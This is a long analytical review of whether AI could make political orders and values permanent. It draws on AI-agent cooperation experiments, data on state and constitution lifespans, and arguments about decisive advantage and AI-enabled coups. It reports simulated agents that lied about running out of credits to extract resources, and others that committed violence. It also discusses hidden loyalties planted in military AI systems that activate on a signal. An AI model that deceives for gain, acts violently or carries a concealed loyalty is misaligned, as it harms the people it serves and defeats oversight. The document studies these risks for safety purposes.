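*ProgressGym* (2024) was an earlier attempt to make AI follow changing values instead of freezing them. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues trained 18 models on historical texts, two for each century from the 13th to the 21st, to stand in for the people of each period. Other AI systems had to keep up with these changing values, predict where they would go next, or interact with them without holding them back. The prediction and interaction tests count closeness to later values as progress. This works for the abolition of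 slavery, but it would also reward an AI system for anticipating a moral decline.

### Cooperation in short games

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied whether groups of AI agents would learn to be generous. Each of 12 agents started with 10 units of a resource. In every round, the agents met in pairs, each with a donor and a recipient, and the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. Donors could see how generous the recipient had recently been. No two agents met more than once, so an agent could benefit from giving only by building a reputation. After 12 rounds, the six agents with the most resources survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

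Over ten generations, groups of GPT-4o agents became less generous in all five runs. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more generous in three of five runs. In those three, the agents gave away an average of 50% to 54% of their resources in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but they suggest that small initial differences can determine whether a society comes to cooperate.

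Groups of Claude agents seemed to do better when they could give up some of their own resources to punish selfish agents, though they hardly ever did so. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished others in about 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

Most newer models rarely cooperate unless the rules give them a reason. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. When they played each game only once, five of the six almost always betrayed their partners. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers then changed the rules. In some versions, the same players met repeatedly, or each player saw a new partner's past behaviour. In others, players could hand their decisions to a mediator with a published plan, or agree on payments that depended on what each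 of them did.

The table shows the average share of the possible gains from cooperation that players achieved, from 0% if everyone betrays to 100% if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the calculated share if users kept switching to whichever models earned the most.

| Rule | All six models equally common | After users switch to the most successful |
|---|---|---|
| Single games | 7% | 2% |
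| Reputation, with changing partners | 23–32% | not calculated |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments | 80% | about 100% |

In the repeated games, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. With the payoffs in this version of the prisoner's dilemma, the formula for repeated games given earlier requires only a 50% chance for cooperation to be rational. Yet the models missed about two fifths of the gains from cooperation until selection removed the weaker players. Reputation worked slightly worse when the models had fuller records of who had betrayed whom, perhaps because they handled long histories badly. AI societies may therefore not be kind just because their members never forget.

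Contracts did best, but the game enforced them. No player could refuse to pay or become strong enough to ignore the rules, so the results help more with designing agreements inside a state than with holding great powers to a treaty.

### Larger groups and simulated societies

Selection among agents had the opposite effect in Willis, Zhao and colleagues' *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026). Three models wrote thousands of strategies for games about shared resources, some when told to help the group and others when told to be selfish. The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who had earned more. The agents were anonymous and could not communicate.

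After 2,000 generations, groups of four reached 57% to 91% of the best possible welfare, depending on the game. Groups of 64 reached only 4% to 23%, and at least four fifths of their users had chosen the selfish attitude. One game doubled every contribution and divided the result equally, so a player who gave 1 unit got back 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. A small group could also consist entirely of helpful agents by luck and do so well that others copied it, which is much less likely with 64 members.

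Selection can strengthen or destroy cooperation, depending on what the rules reward. More intelligent agents still need good rules. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that most groups of AI agents in an earlier experiment used up a renewable resource. It also cites studies in which better reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation, and in which capable models failed to coordinate even when doing so had no downside for them.

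*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) studied agents living together for longer, in five simulated towns that were each meant to run for 15 days. Each town began with ten agents, the same laws and more than 120 tools, including ones for stealing, hitting and burning down buildings. The agents could pass new laws with 70% of the vote, and could die if they ran out of energy.

| Model in the town | Survivors out of ten | What happened |
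|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No recorded crimes, 58 proposals, 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crimes increased steadily throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson, with every agent dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Hardly any crimes, but also no votes |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | Many votes, and crimes that rose quickly and then levelled off |

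The GPT-5-mini town shows that agents can be nearly harmless and still fail to cooperate. The agents in Claude's town were peaceful but not honest. In 18 cases, an agent announced that it was out of credits and would shut down unless others sent some, while the town's accounts showed that it still had credits. The agents also voted yes on almost everything, which Akkil and colleagues count as a sign of rubber-stamping.

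The agents' behaviour also depended on their neighbours. Crimes made up 4.6% of actions in the town of Grok agents, but only 0.4% of the Grok agents' actions in the mixed town. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town and three in the mixed town. If values depend this much on neighbours, verifying each AI system before signing a treaty would not be enough, because its behaviour might change once it worked alongside the other side's systems. But these figures come from a single run of each town, and the researchers used each company's cheaper models. Other runs had broadly the same outcomes with different numbers.

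### From days to centuries

None of these experiments comes close to measuring the risks that matter over a million years. Menon and colleagues ran each test of the investment fund ten times. If a test produces no failures in ten runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 26% per run, at the usual 95% confidence level. To have even odds of lasting a million years, a system needs a yearly risk of failure below 7 in 10 million. Showing this with the same confidence would take about 4.3 million years of operation without a failure.

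They could collect those years by running a million copies of a system side by side for a little over four years. But the copies would share any hidden flaw, and none would have worked for longer than that or encountered the inventions of the next millennium.

The generations in these games also differ from human generations. Willis and colleagues simulated 2,000 generations, all using strategies that the models had written before the start, and they call their analysis "structural rather than predictive". *CoopEval* calculated selection from games that its six models had already played. No agent in either study could invent a weapon, design its own successor or rewrite the rules, which are the events most likely to upset a long peace.

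Short experiments are better at refuting general claims than at confirming them. A few games are enough to show that capable AI agents don't always cooperate by default, and that a fresh system doesn't always correct the drift of the one it replaces. Early collapse is also more informative than early success. The Grok town failed in four days, so a century of peace from the same agents under the same laws is unlikely. Claude's town was peaceful for 15 days, but that is weak evidence that it would remain peaceful even into its second year.

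## Why states, constitutions and treaties have ended, and which causes AI would remove

Human institutions have a far longer record than AI agents. Historians know roughly when hundreds of states began and ended, and political scientists have dated hundreds of national constitutions. But nearly all these institutions depended on people who grew old, changed their minds and could refuse orders, so their record is only a starting point for judging institutions that AI systems would run.

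### How long states have lasted

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), the ecologist Marten Scheffer and his colleagues analysed 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, using a method from medicine for working out how the risk of death changes with age. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. The average lifespan was about 200 years.

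Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) explains that a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, so few people live past 100. The risk to states, by contrast, stopped rising, so a few of them lasted for millennia. Scheffer told his university's magazine, Resource, that the form of government made very little difference to a state's chances of survival (*Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan*, 2023).

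Luke Kemp, one of the team, reports in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* that a second database of 291 states and other political units showed the same pattern. The first database also showed it when the team left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived. An earlier study of 42 empires had found that an empire's risk of ending was the same at age 20 as at age 200, but it did not include some empires of its period or any after AD 600.

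These studies count several kinds of ending together. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) explains that an entry may end with the collapse of a whole society, a coup that replaced one ruling family with another, or a change of political form, such as Rome's move from republic to empire. Historians also disagree about dates, so the team used both early and late estimates. The Byzantine Empire, for example, could have ended when Constantinople fell in 1453, when crusaders sacked it in 1204, or when the empire lost much of its territory in the 7th century. CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, has also recorded the data under a stricter rule, by which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. The looser rule is suited to measuring how long rulers last, but it exaggerates how often laws and values changed, because a new dynasty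 could keep most of them.

### What rising, flat and falling risk imply

Suppose a government has lasted 200 years and has a 1 in 200 chance of falling in the coming year. How much longer it is likely to last depends on how that risk changes as the government ages.

| How the yearly risk changes | Survives another 200 years | Another 1,000 years | Another 10,000 years | Another million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
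| Doubles every century | 12% | practically nil | practically nil | practically nil |
| Stays flat | 37% | 0.7% | practically nil | practically nil |
| Halves each time the government's age doubles | 50% | 17% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Falls to a quarter each time its age doubles | 61% | 43% | 38% | 37% |

After their first two centuries, the states in Scheffer's sample look like the second row. A flat risk is enough to produce a few very old states. If 150 of them reached the age of 200, about one would last another thousand years. An old state is therefore not necessarily an unusually durable one, and its age gives little reason to expect it to last another ten thousand years.

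Only the last row gives a real chance of lasting a million years, and most of the risk in that row comes in the first few centuries. Its rate of improvement is the same as in the most favourable version of lock-in escape velocity, and nothing in the record of premodern states resembles it.

### Constitutions and treaties

Constitutions have been much less durable than states. Only half last more than 19 years, according to Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Endurance of National Constitutions*. Elkins's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (I-CONnect, 2009) gives their estimate of the yearly risk that a constitution ends, which peaks at about 27 in 1,000 at age 15 and declines to about 20 in 1,000 by age 50. The two results are not quite consistent, because if the risk never exceeded 27 in 1,000, about 59% of constitutions would still be in force after 19 years. The estimate is therefore more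 reliable for how the risk changes with age than for its exact level.

The annual risk that a constitution will end falls only slowly as it ages. If the risk had halved each time a constitution's age doubled, it would have dropped to about 8 in 1,000 by age 50. A constitution whose risk stayed at 20 in 1,000 from that age on would have about a 1 in 200 million chance of lasting 1,000 years.

In an earlier working paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton treated ambitious leaders as a principal threat to constitutions and found that wars and other crises destabilised them. A constitution's design also affects how long it lasts. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports on Ginsburg and Melton's study of why Norway's constitution had lasted 200 years. Only 14 of the 900 national constitutions ever enacted had reached 100. Many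 of the 900 were too young to have done so, but Norway's is still exceptional. Ginsburg and Melton thought its greatest strength was how easy it is to change.

Treaty lifespans are harder to interpret because treaties end in different ways. Germany and the Soviet Union signed a ten-year non-aggression pact in August 1939, and Germany invaded 22 months later. The United States left the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. The alliance between England and Portugal dates from the 14th century and is still formally in force. Yet it lapsed while Spain's kings ruled Portugal from 1580 to 1640, and in 1890 Britain threatened force to make Portugal withdraw from territory in Africa.

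AI enforcers could have stopped Germany's attack, and they could have stopped the United States from withdrawing if the treaty had contained no exit clause. They would be less help with an alliance that both sides formally keep but no longer rely on.

### Foreign intervention

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give four reasons why governments have failed to last, though they don't consider the list complete. They use these reasons to argue that past instability is weak evidence about a future in which these causes might be absent.

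The first cause is interference from outside. While Japan was largely isolated, its government suppressed guns almost completely. Then an American fleet arrived in 1853, and Japan rearmed, presumably because it feared war with well-equipped foreigners. The Tokugawa shoguns had ruled since 1603, but after more than two centuries of isolation they were unprepared for an outsider with better weapons, and they lost power in 1868.

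A world government would have no foreign rivals on Earth. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that such a government has been technologically feasible only for a short time, so its absence so far is weak evidence about whether one will arise. But AI alone wouldn't remove the threat from foreign rivals. In a world of several powers, each would still face the others, and their weapons might improve faster than before.

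A single government could also break into parts that become foreign to one another. The Mongol Empire was stronger than any of its neighbours, but after the Great Khan Möngke died in 1259, rival members of his family fought over the succession and the empire split into separate khanates. AI commanders would make such a split less likely if they all served one constitution, but not if they were loyal to different heirs.

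### Ageing and succession

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the biggest obstacle to lasting totalitarian rule has been succession. In extracts from his essay "The Totalitarian Threat", posted on Econlib (2005), he points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death. Hitler's regime is the exception, since it ended in military defeat. Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be brief or the world was lucky.

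Caplan's answer combines succession with foreign influence. A totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world, or it will fall behind its rivals. But leaders who see that freer societies are richer and happier may stop believing in their own system. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, so he considers movement towards any world government the main political danger, and anything that solves the problem of succession the main technological one.

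In another Econlib post, Caplan suggests that successors are often milder because revolutions bring violent true believers to power, while established regimes attract cautious careerists, who greatly outnumber the believers after two generations. He still thinks China was amazingly lucky to get Deng instead of a second Maoist fanatic.

Anders Sandberg, however, estimated that without ageing, authoritarian leaders would rule for only four years longer than their average of about 12. He described the estimate on a podcast, Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. Using a database of political leaders, he fitted a statistical model of how a leader's age changes the chance of losing power, then removed the effect of ageing. New dictators are in great danger because they have many enemies. The danger declines as they get rid of competitors,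 then slowly rises again, partly because of age. Relatively few die of natural causes in office, and most are overthrown by the powerful people around them.

*AGI and Lock-in* still described the published version as forthcoming in 2023, and none seems to have appeared since. The estimate therefore rests on a short spoken description, without the full data or the margin of error.

Caplan and Sandberg disagree sharply about Stalin. Caplan has put the chance that an unageing Stalin would still have been in power in 2018 at 80%, which implies a yearly risk of losing power of about 1 in 290 from 1953 onwards. An average rule of 16 years implies a constant yearly risk of about 1 in 16. But Stalin was not an average dictator, and an average can hide a few extreme cases. An average gain of four years could mean that every dictator rules for four more years, or that one in 50 rules for 200 more and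 the rest gain nothing. The second possibility is far more worrying for permanence, and a database of leaders who all aged can't rule it out.

Sandberg measured how long individuals keep power, whereas Caplan is mainly concerned with how much a regime changes when its leader loses power. Even if ageing removes few dictators, it may remove the ones whose successors would differ most from them.

Longer lives have had mixed effects so far. The political scientist Jacob Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Possible reasons include better medicine and better methods of keeping power. *Survival and longevity of European rulers* found that western European rulers since 1354 grew older on average but reigned for shorter periods, because they also came to the throne later. Neither trend shows what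 would happen if a ruler never had to leave power.

AI could remove ageing as a cause of political change, either through medical progress or by replacing human rulers with systems that don't age. A ruler who didn't age could still change his mind or be removed by his colleagues. Ending ageing would therefore lengthen a dictator's rule most if he also no longer needed those colleagues.

### New technology

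New inventions can favour new values or help them spread. The printing press did much to spread Protestantism, which ended the Catholic Church's near-monopoly in western Europe. Much earlier, farming brought people together in larger groups, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think probably made them more accepting of hierarchy.

This cause would disappear at technological maturity, because no major inventions would be left to make. The three authors think it could stop mattering much sooner. If one coalition already dominated the world and had as many loyal AI systems as it wanted, hardly any invention would let a powerless group defeat it.

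Before then, though, AI might make the problem much worse. Technological progress and social processes cause most wars and shifts of power, and AI systems that think much faster than people could speed up both. If upheavals came 100 times as often, a state that would have lasted 200 years would last two. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that leaders might have to make their societies far more stable just to stay in power for an ordinary lifetime.

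Dominance also does not protect against ideas that win over the people in charge. Protestantism survived partly because princes who already had armies converted to it. A ruling coalition of AI systems would have to resist persuasion as well as attack. Whether the systems could resist persuasion would depend on how firmly they hold their values.

### Rebellion and defection

In December 1989, protesters in Romania overthrew the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu without defeating the army, because it stopped obeying him. The army at first fired on the protesters, but it changed sides on 22 December, and Ceaușescu fled the capital by helicopter the same day. Three days later a firing squad of soldiers executed him.

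Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman distinguish rebellions that need the help or tolerance of the government's own forces from those that could succeed against loyal forces. Replacing soldiers and police with loyal AI systems would end the first kind. The second kind would be hopeless if the government were strong enough compared with its population.

AI wouldn't remove leaders' ambition, which Elkins and colleagues considered very dangerous to constitutions. Ceaușescu's generals needed thousands of soldiers to follow them. Someone who gained control of an army of obedient machines might not need followers, so coups could become rarer overall but easier for a few people.

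### Causes missing from the list

Conquests and coups may only finish off states that were already weak. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on Scheffer's team, argues that droughts and other disasters are often just triggers, whose effect depends on conditions inside a society. The team suggests that states might weaken through environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality, or institutions that enrich a small elite, but its data cannot establish which of these mattered. Separate evidence gives some support for gradual weakening. Shortly before they collapsed, the populations of Europe's first farmers and of the Pueblo societies in what is now the south-western United States recovered more slowly from shocks such as droughts.

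AI would weaken some of these deeper causes more than others. Inequality threatens a government mainly because angry people can act, and they could do much less against machines. A ruined harvest would matter little to a government whose officials were AI systems, which need electricity rather than food. But an AI-run state would probably be more complex than any before it, and conflict within the elite could continue as long as more than one person or AI system had real power.

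The remaining causes would matter a great deal over a million years. Suppose the four causes on the list accounted for 99% of the risk to a state with a 1 in 200 yearly chance of ending, and AI removed all four. The state's average lifespan would rise from 200 years to 20,000, but it would still have practically no chance of lasting a million. To give it an even chance, AI would have to cut the yearly risk by a factor of about 7,000. Permanence would therefore require AI to deal with each known cause of collapse, and the causes nobody has listed to be extraordinarily rare.

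### Old names and new values

The institutions that have lasted longest have usually changed a lot. Norway's 1814 constitution barred Jews from the country until 1851. The US Constitution protected slavery until 1865, and it took a civil war to change that. Someone who wanted to preserve the original values of either document would not count its survival as a success.

Religious bodies have a better claim to have kept their beliefs. Catholics still have a pope and still recite a creed from the 4th century, with one disputed addition. But while the Church kept its central beliefs about God, it reversed its position on how a state should treat people who reject them. In 1864 Pius IX condemned the idea that everyone is free to choose their religion, and in 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared religious freedom a right.

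Tim Lenton, another member of Scheffer's team, says in the Washington State University account that the societies that survived crises and lasted much longer "had to reinvent themselves". Old texts make this easier because they leave many questions open. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology has created, so each generation works out an answer it can accept.

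A political order that stored its founders' values in a mind would lose the freedom to reinterpret them, since later officials could ask the mind what it meant. That would help preserve the values, but most old institutions have survived through such reinterpretation. A government without rivals might not need to adapt, but one with rivals might be unable to keep both its founders' values and its position.

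### Do societies harden with age?

MacAskill believes that history shows a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity", in which a society is easy to shape at first and much harder to change later. He compares such a society to molten glass, which a glassblower can form into many shapes until it cools. One of his examples is ancient China, where philosophies competed intensely during the Hundred Schools of Thought period. By the Song dynasty, more than a thousand years later, Chinese culture was much more resistant to new ideas.

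The philosopher Eric Schliesser objects, in the series on Crooked Timber, that MacAskill offers no way to measure plasticity and little evidence that the present is unusually plastic. MacAskill himself describes today's world as increasingly homogeneous. Schliesser also points out that the Hundred Schools flourished during the Warring States period, when many ideas could compete because no empire controlled the whole country. On this reading, conquest ended the competition, and MacAskill attributes most of his examples of long-lasting values to conquest too. If so, people who fear lock-in should study the institutions that prevent empires. Schliesser thinks MacAskill pays too little attention to these institutions because he treats technology as the deciding factor. Writing is one technology that greatly increased the variety of ideas.

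The history of states gives little support to MacAskill's image of cooling glass. Premodern states became more likely to end as they aged through their first two centuries, and constitutions became only slightly more secure after their first 15 years. But values can outlive states. No Chinese dynasty of the past two thousand years lasted much more than 300 years, yet Confucian ideas survived each dynasty's fall. His claim is more plausible for cultures than for governments, although a few examples can't establish it for either.

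His case for future lock-in doesn't depend on this pattern. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably but always comes to rest. On this view, constant change in the past is weak evidence of constant change in the future, because death, new inventions and outside rivals drove much of it, and all three might end. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks history rules out permanence, but it gives no positive evidence that society will settle. People have seen many roulette balls stop, which is why they expect the next one to, but nobody has seen a civilisation settle.

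*AGI and Lock-in* assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up a lasting institution. Schliesser also finds it utopian to expect them to choose something close to world peace. Their agreement would be enough for lock-in but might not be necessary, because one power could defeat the others. MacAskill also argues that a single country could use AI to lock in its own institutions, and that these could last indefinitely if the country later dominated the world or could always keep its share of power.

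## Whether power would stay divided

No ruler or country has ever been able to defeat all the others together. A permanent world order needs an actor with that much power, known as a decisive advantage, unless the strongest powers all agree to create the order. Cooperation without a ruler needs rough equality, because a power that could defeat everyone else might gain more by attacking than by keeping its word. Which of these two views is right therefore depends largely on whether one actor could gain a decisive advantage.

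### How a lead grows

Suppose two countries follow the same path in AI, with one six months behind the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 2^(6/12), or about 1.4, times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 2^6, or 64, times as capable.

| Capability doubles every | Ratio with a 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
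| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Month | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that developers were increasing the computing power behind the largest training runs by about 4.5 times a year. Better algorithms and better use of finished models each added roughly another factor of three. Together, these increase effective computing power more than thirtyfold a year, so the leading country would have at least 5.5 times as much as a country six months behind. The estimate dates from early 2025, and it measures what goes into a model, so a model with 5.5 times the effective computing power is not necessarily 5.5 times as useful.

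If capability doubles at a steady pace, a rival that stays a fixed time behind the leader also stays behind by a fixed ratio, but if progress accelerates, the ratio grows. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, the next 6, the next 3 and every later one 1.5, and the rival always stays six months behind. When the leader completes its first doubling, it is 1.4 times as capable as the rival. Less than a year later it is almost five times as capable, and the ratio eventually settles at 16.

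An economic lead could grow in a similar way. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, asked whether the leading country could come to dominate the world without attacking anyone. Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. After AGI, though, an economy might grow faster as it got larger, because its output would include more AI researchers and robots.

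Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. The leader starts with 60% of world output, and everyone else forms a single trading bloc with 40%. When the leader's economy has grown tenfold, it produces 86% of world output. When it has grown a thousandfold, it produces 99.8%, even though the bloc has tripled its output. If the starting shares were reversed, the bloc would pull away instead. If the two sides traded goods and ideas so freely that both grew at the joint economy's rate, the leader would stay at 60%.

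The leader must therefore start out larger than any bloc that could form against it and keep its advantages to itself. Forethought summarises Davidson as concluding that the leader could come to produce more than 99% of world output, but only if it tried hard to.

### What holds a leader back

Copying an AI model usually costs less than developing one. A rival can steal the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, or train its own model on the leader's outputs. One theft can erase a lead of any size, so the further ahead a leader gets, the more it has to lose from poor security.

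But espionage may become harder. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a copy of Davidson's essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that leaks would stop once AI systems had replaced a laboratory's staff, because no employee would know the important secrets and no human spy could get a job there. The leader's AI systems would also be better than its rivals' at defending against hackers. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, expects that a country would still find it very hard to hide from competitors that it had begun to accelerate.

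Both could be right, because satellites can show a new power station and the heat from a data centre, but not which algorithm runs inside. This information would be enough to check compliance with an agreement to slow down, but it would not help a rival catch up.

Diminishing returns would make any lead in AI less useful. If military strength rose only with the square root of AI capability, a 64-fold lead in capability would give an 8-fold lead in strength. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. A new weapon also needs factories, materials and tests. If the leader took a year to turn a discovery into deployed weapons, a rival six months behind would have time to make the same discovery and start building.

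The leader would also need advanced chips, and Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan hold essential parts of the supply chain for them. MacAskill thinks chips would become the bottleneck in the early stages of rapid AI progress, which would give these countries considerable bargaining power. He suggests that democratic allies of the United States build more data centres and take on more of the supply chain. But this bargaining power could fade quickly. A leader with a large stock of chips could keep improving its software during an embargo and use the time to learn to make chips itself.

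Finally, the weaker powers could combine. Five powers that are each a quarter as strong as the leader outweigh it if they can pool their strength, but it would take 65 if each were only 1/64 as strong. The commenter on LessWrong thought that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world unless the others attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. A coalition therefore has to act early, when its members are least sure that they face a threat and each might do better by making a separate deal with the leader.

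### Coups with AI systems

Power could be evenly divided among countries and still be concentrated in a few people within each. Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could help a small group seize a state, including a democratic one. Until now, plotters have needed helpers, any of whom could refuse or expose the plot. If each helper has a 10% chance of exposing it, a plot that needs 20 officers has a 12% chance of staying secret, while one that needs only two engineers has an 81% chance.

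The paper describes three ways that AI could remove this check. Leaders could openly build AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to an institution. Somebody could give systems a hidden loyalty that testers fail to find, so that an army's machines obey the general staff until they receive a signal. Or a small group, perhaps the heads of one AI company, could have sole access to systems that are far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

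Forethought lists several safeguards against such a coup. Developers could make AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. Testers could search for hidden loyalties, and security rules could limit what even a company's top executives can do with its models. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers, have more than one branch of government oversee it, and require enough transparency for outsiders to notice trouble. MacAskill would also give citizens wide access to highly capable AI advisers, which they could consult on how to protect a democratic distribution of power.

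Dividing contracts among several suppliers makes a coup less likely only if each supplier's machines are too weak to win alone, or if the other suppliers' machines would resist. Suppose a plotter has an independent 10% chance of corrupting each of three suppliers. If the coup needs the machines of all three, its chance of success is 0.1%. But if any one supplier's machines could capture the capital, the chance is 27%, compared with 10% with a single supplier.

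If an army refuses unlawful orders, someone has to decide what is lawful. It can't protect anyone from a president who can retrain it, but if nobody can retrain it, it will permanently enforce the country's current constitution. A reasonable compromise would be to require the legislature, the courts and the executive to approve any change to its training together, though a party that controlled all three could still make one.

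These safeguards are also easier to adopt before anyone has such systems, because a leader who already commands a loyal machine army would have to agree to give it up. MacAskill adds that democracies could turn into autocracies once they no longer need human labour for their economies or armies, so he doesn't want even a democratic country to dominate the world.

### Defence on Earth

Strong defences could protect a weak power even from a much stronger one. If taking territory takes *c* times as many resources as holding it, a power with at least 1/(1 + *c*) of the world's resources can hold out against all the others together. The last column of the table gives the fastest progress at which a country six months behind could still defend itself against the leader alone.

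| Cost of taking compared with holding | Smallest share that is safe from everyone else | Fastest safe doubling time for a country six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 33% | 6 months |
| 4 times | 20% | 3 months |
| 10 times | 9% | 1.8 months |
| 64 times | 1.5% | 1 month |

If capability doubled every month, a country six months behind would face a rival 64 times as capable. Even a tenfold advantage for the defender, enormous by today's military standards, would not save it. Strength isn't a single quantity, but this simplified example explains why people who expect very fast progress worry about a decisive advantage even if defence is easier than attack.

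Forethought notes that past periods of defence-dominance were temporary. Castles and trenches favoured the defender until new weapons overcame them. MacAskill's argument for a permanent balance of power requires defence to keep its advantage both before and after technological maturity. If five major changes in weapons lie ahead and each has a 90% chance of leaving defence with the advantage, the chance that defence keeps it through all five is 59%.

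Nuclear weapons have let countries with small armies deter much larger ones, because they can make an invasion far too dangerous to attempt even though they do not stop an invader from taking territory. A power that could shoot down nearly every missile might no longer be deterred. The United States plans to place interceptors in orbit as part of Golden Dome, its missile defence programme. In a November 2026 podcast episode in Forethought's *ForeWord*, Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discussed whether dominance in space could undermine nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it.

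Their discussion starts from the possibility that SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. SpaceX carried more than 2,200 tons to orbit in 2025, over 80% of the world total, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *SpaceX has a monopoly — but that’s not a problem* (2026). RAND's *Blind Spot Indicators for Space* gives China about a 20% chance of overtaking the United States in annual launches by 2030. Even if it did, China might still lift less, because American rockets tend to carry more satellites at a time.

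A country with such a lead might try to keep its rivals out of space altogether. The rivals could respond by jamming or hacking its satellites, firing lasers at them from the ground, or attacking its launch sites. Launch sites are few and fixed, so a monopoly on launches might be hard to defend on Earth even if it gave the country control of orbit. But attacking the sites would mean starting a war with a nuclear power, and rivals might hesitate until it was too late.

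### Control of the solar system

*3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that if nobody wins control of the Earth, the contest will move to the Sun's energy, and then to the galaxy. In the second stage, a company or country could mine asteroids, turn the material into solar collectors, and use their power to mine more. This would eventually produce a Dyson swarm, a vast number of collectors orbiting the Sun.

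This kind of growth favors whoever starts first. In a construction plan by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, 99% of the material arrives in the last four of 31 years. *3 stages* calculates that four years after the process begins to feed itself, the first mover has about 80 times its original collecting area. If it had invested $500 million, a rival starting then would have to invest $40 billion to catch up. The leader might not need to attack rivals, because collectors closer to the Sun can shade those further out.

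Readers of the essay raised three good objections. One pointed out that factories able to copy themselves in space could presumably do so on Earth too, so any country that had them would already be racing to expand and would not give a rival a year's start. Another thought growth on Earth might produce a decisive advantage before space mattered. A third doubted that anyone could build so much in secret, because so little of the necessary technology exists. The author estimates that a full swarm would take 20 to 60 years to build, but admits that this is a subjective opinion. Still, the basic worry requires only a process that keeps doubling and a rival that reacts late, not secrecy or a full swarm.

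### Star systems and weapons without a defence

Stars are so far apart that holding a star system may be much easier than taking one. An attacker has to travel several light years and bring or build everything it needs, while the defender already has a whole star's energy. That would support MacAskill's claim that the first owners of star systems could keep them indefinitely. Settlement could also begin soon after rapid AI progress. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each craft could carry an AI system and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival.

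Physics also gives attackers some advantages. An object travelling at 99% of the speed of light from a star 10 light years away arrives only about 37 days after the light from its launch, so the defender has little warning. A small object at that speed carries enormous energy. Defenders know where attackers might come from, but planets and large structures move predictably and are easy to aim at from a distance.

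Carlsmith reports that people often tell him they are confident that defence would dominate in space. He finds their confidence surprising, though he says he is no expert on the physics. If defence were weak, peaceful settlers would have to keep up in an arms race with what he calls locusts, rivals that want only to grow, and the locusts would enjoy building weapons. A reader of the talk put the chance of defence-dominance at perhaps 80%, and inferred that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. On that estimate, anyone who relied on defence-dominance for a permanent peace would be accepting a one in five chance of being wrong.

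Even perfect defences against conquest might not keep a civilisation safe. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) argues that some dangers could destroy a civilisation spread across the galaxy, including self-replicating machines, strange matter and vacuum decay. In vacuum decay, which is only a theoretical possibility, a region of space would collapse into a more stable state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, and nobody could detect it in advance or stop it.

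Suppose 100 billion settled star systems each have a one in a trillion chance per century of causing such a disaster, by accident or on purpose. The galaxy then has a 90% chance of surviving a century, a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. Dividing power more widely lowers these chances, because each additional independent power could also cause the disaster. JordanStone concludes that the disaster is almost inevitable without an extremely widespread and effective system of governance.

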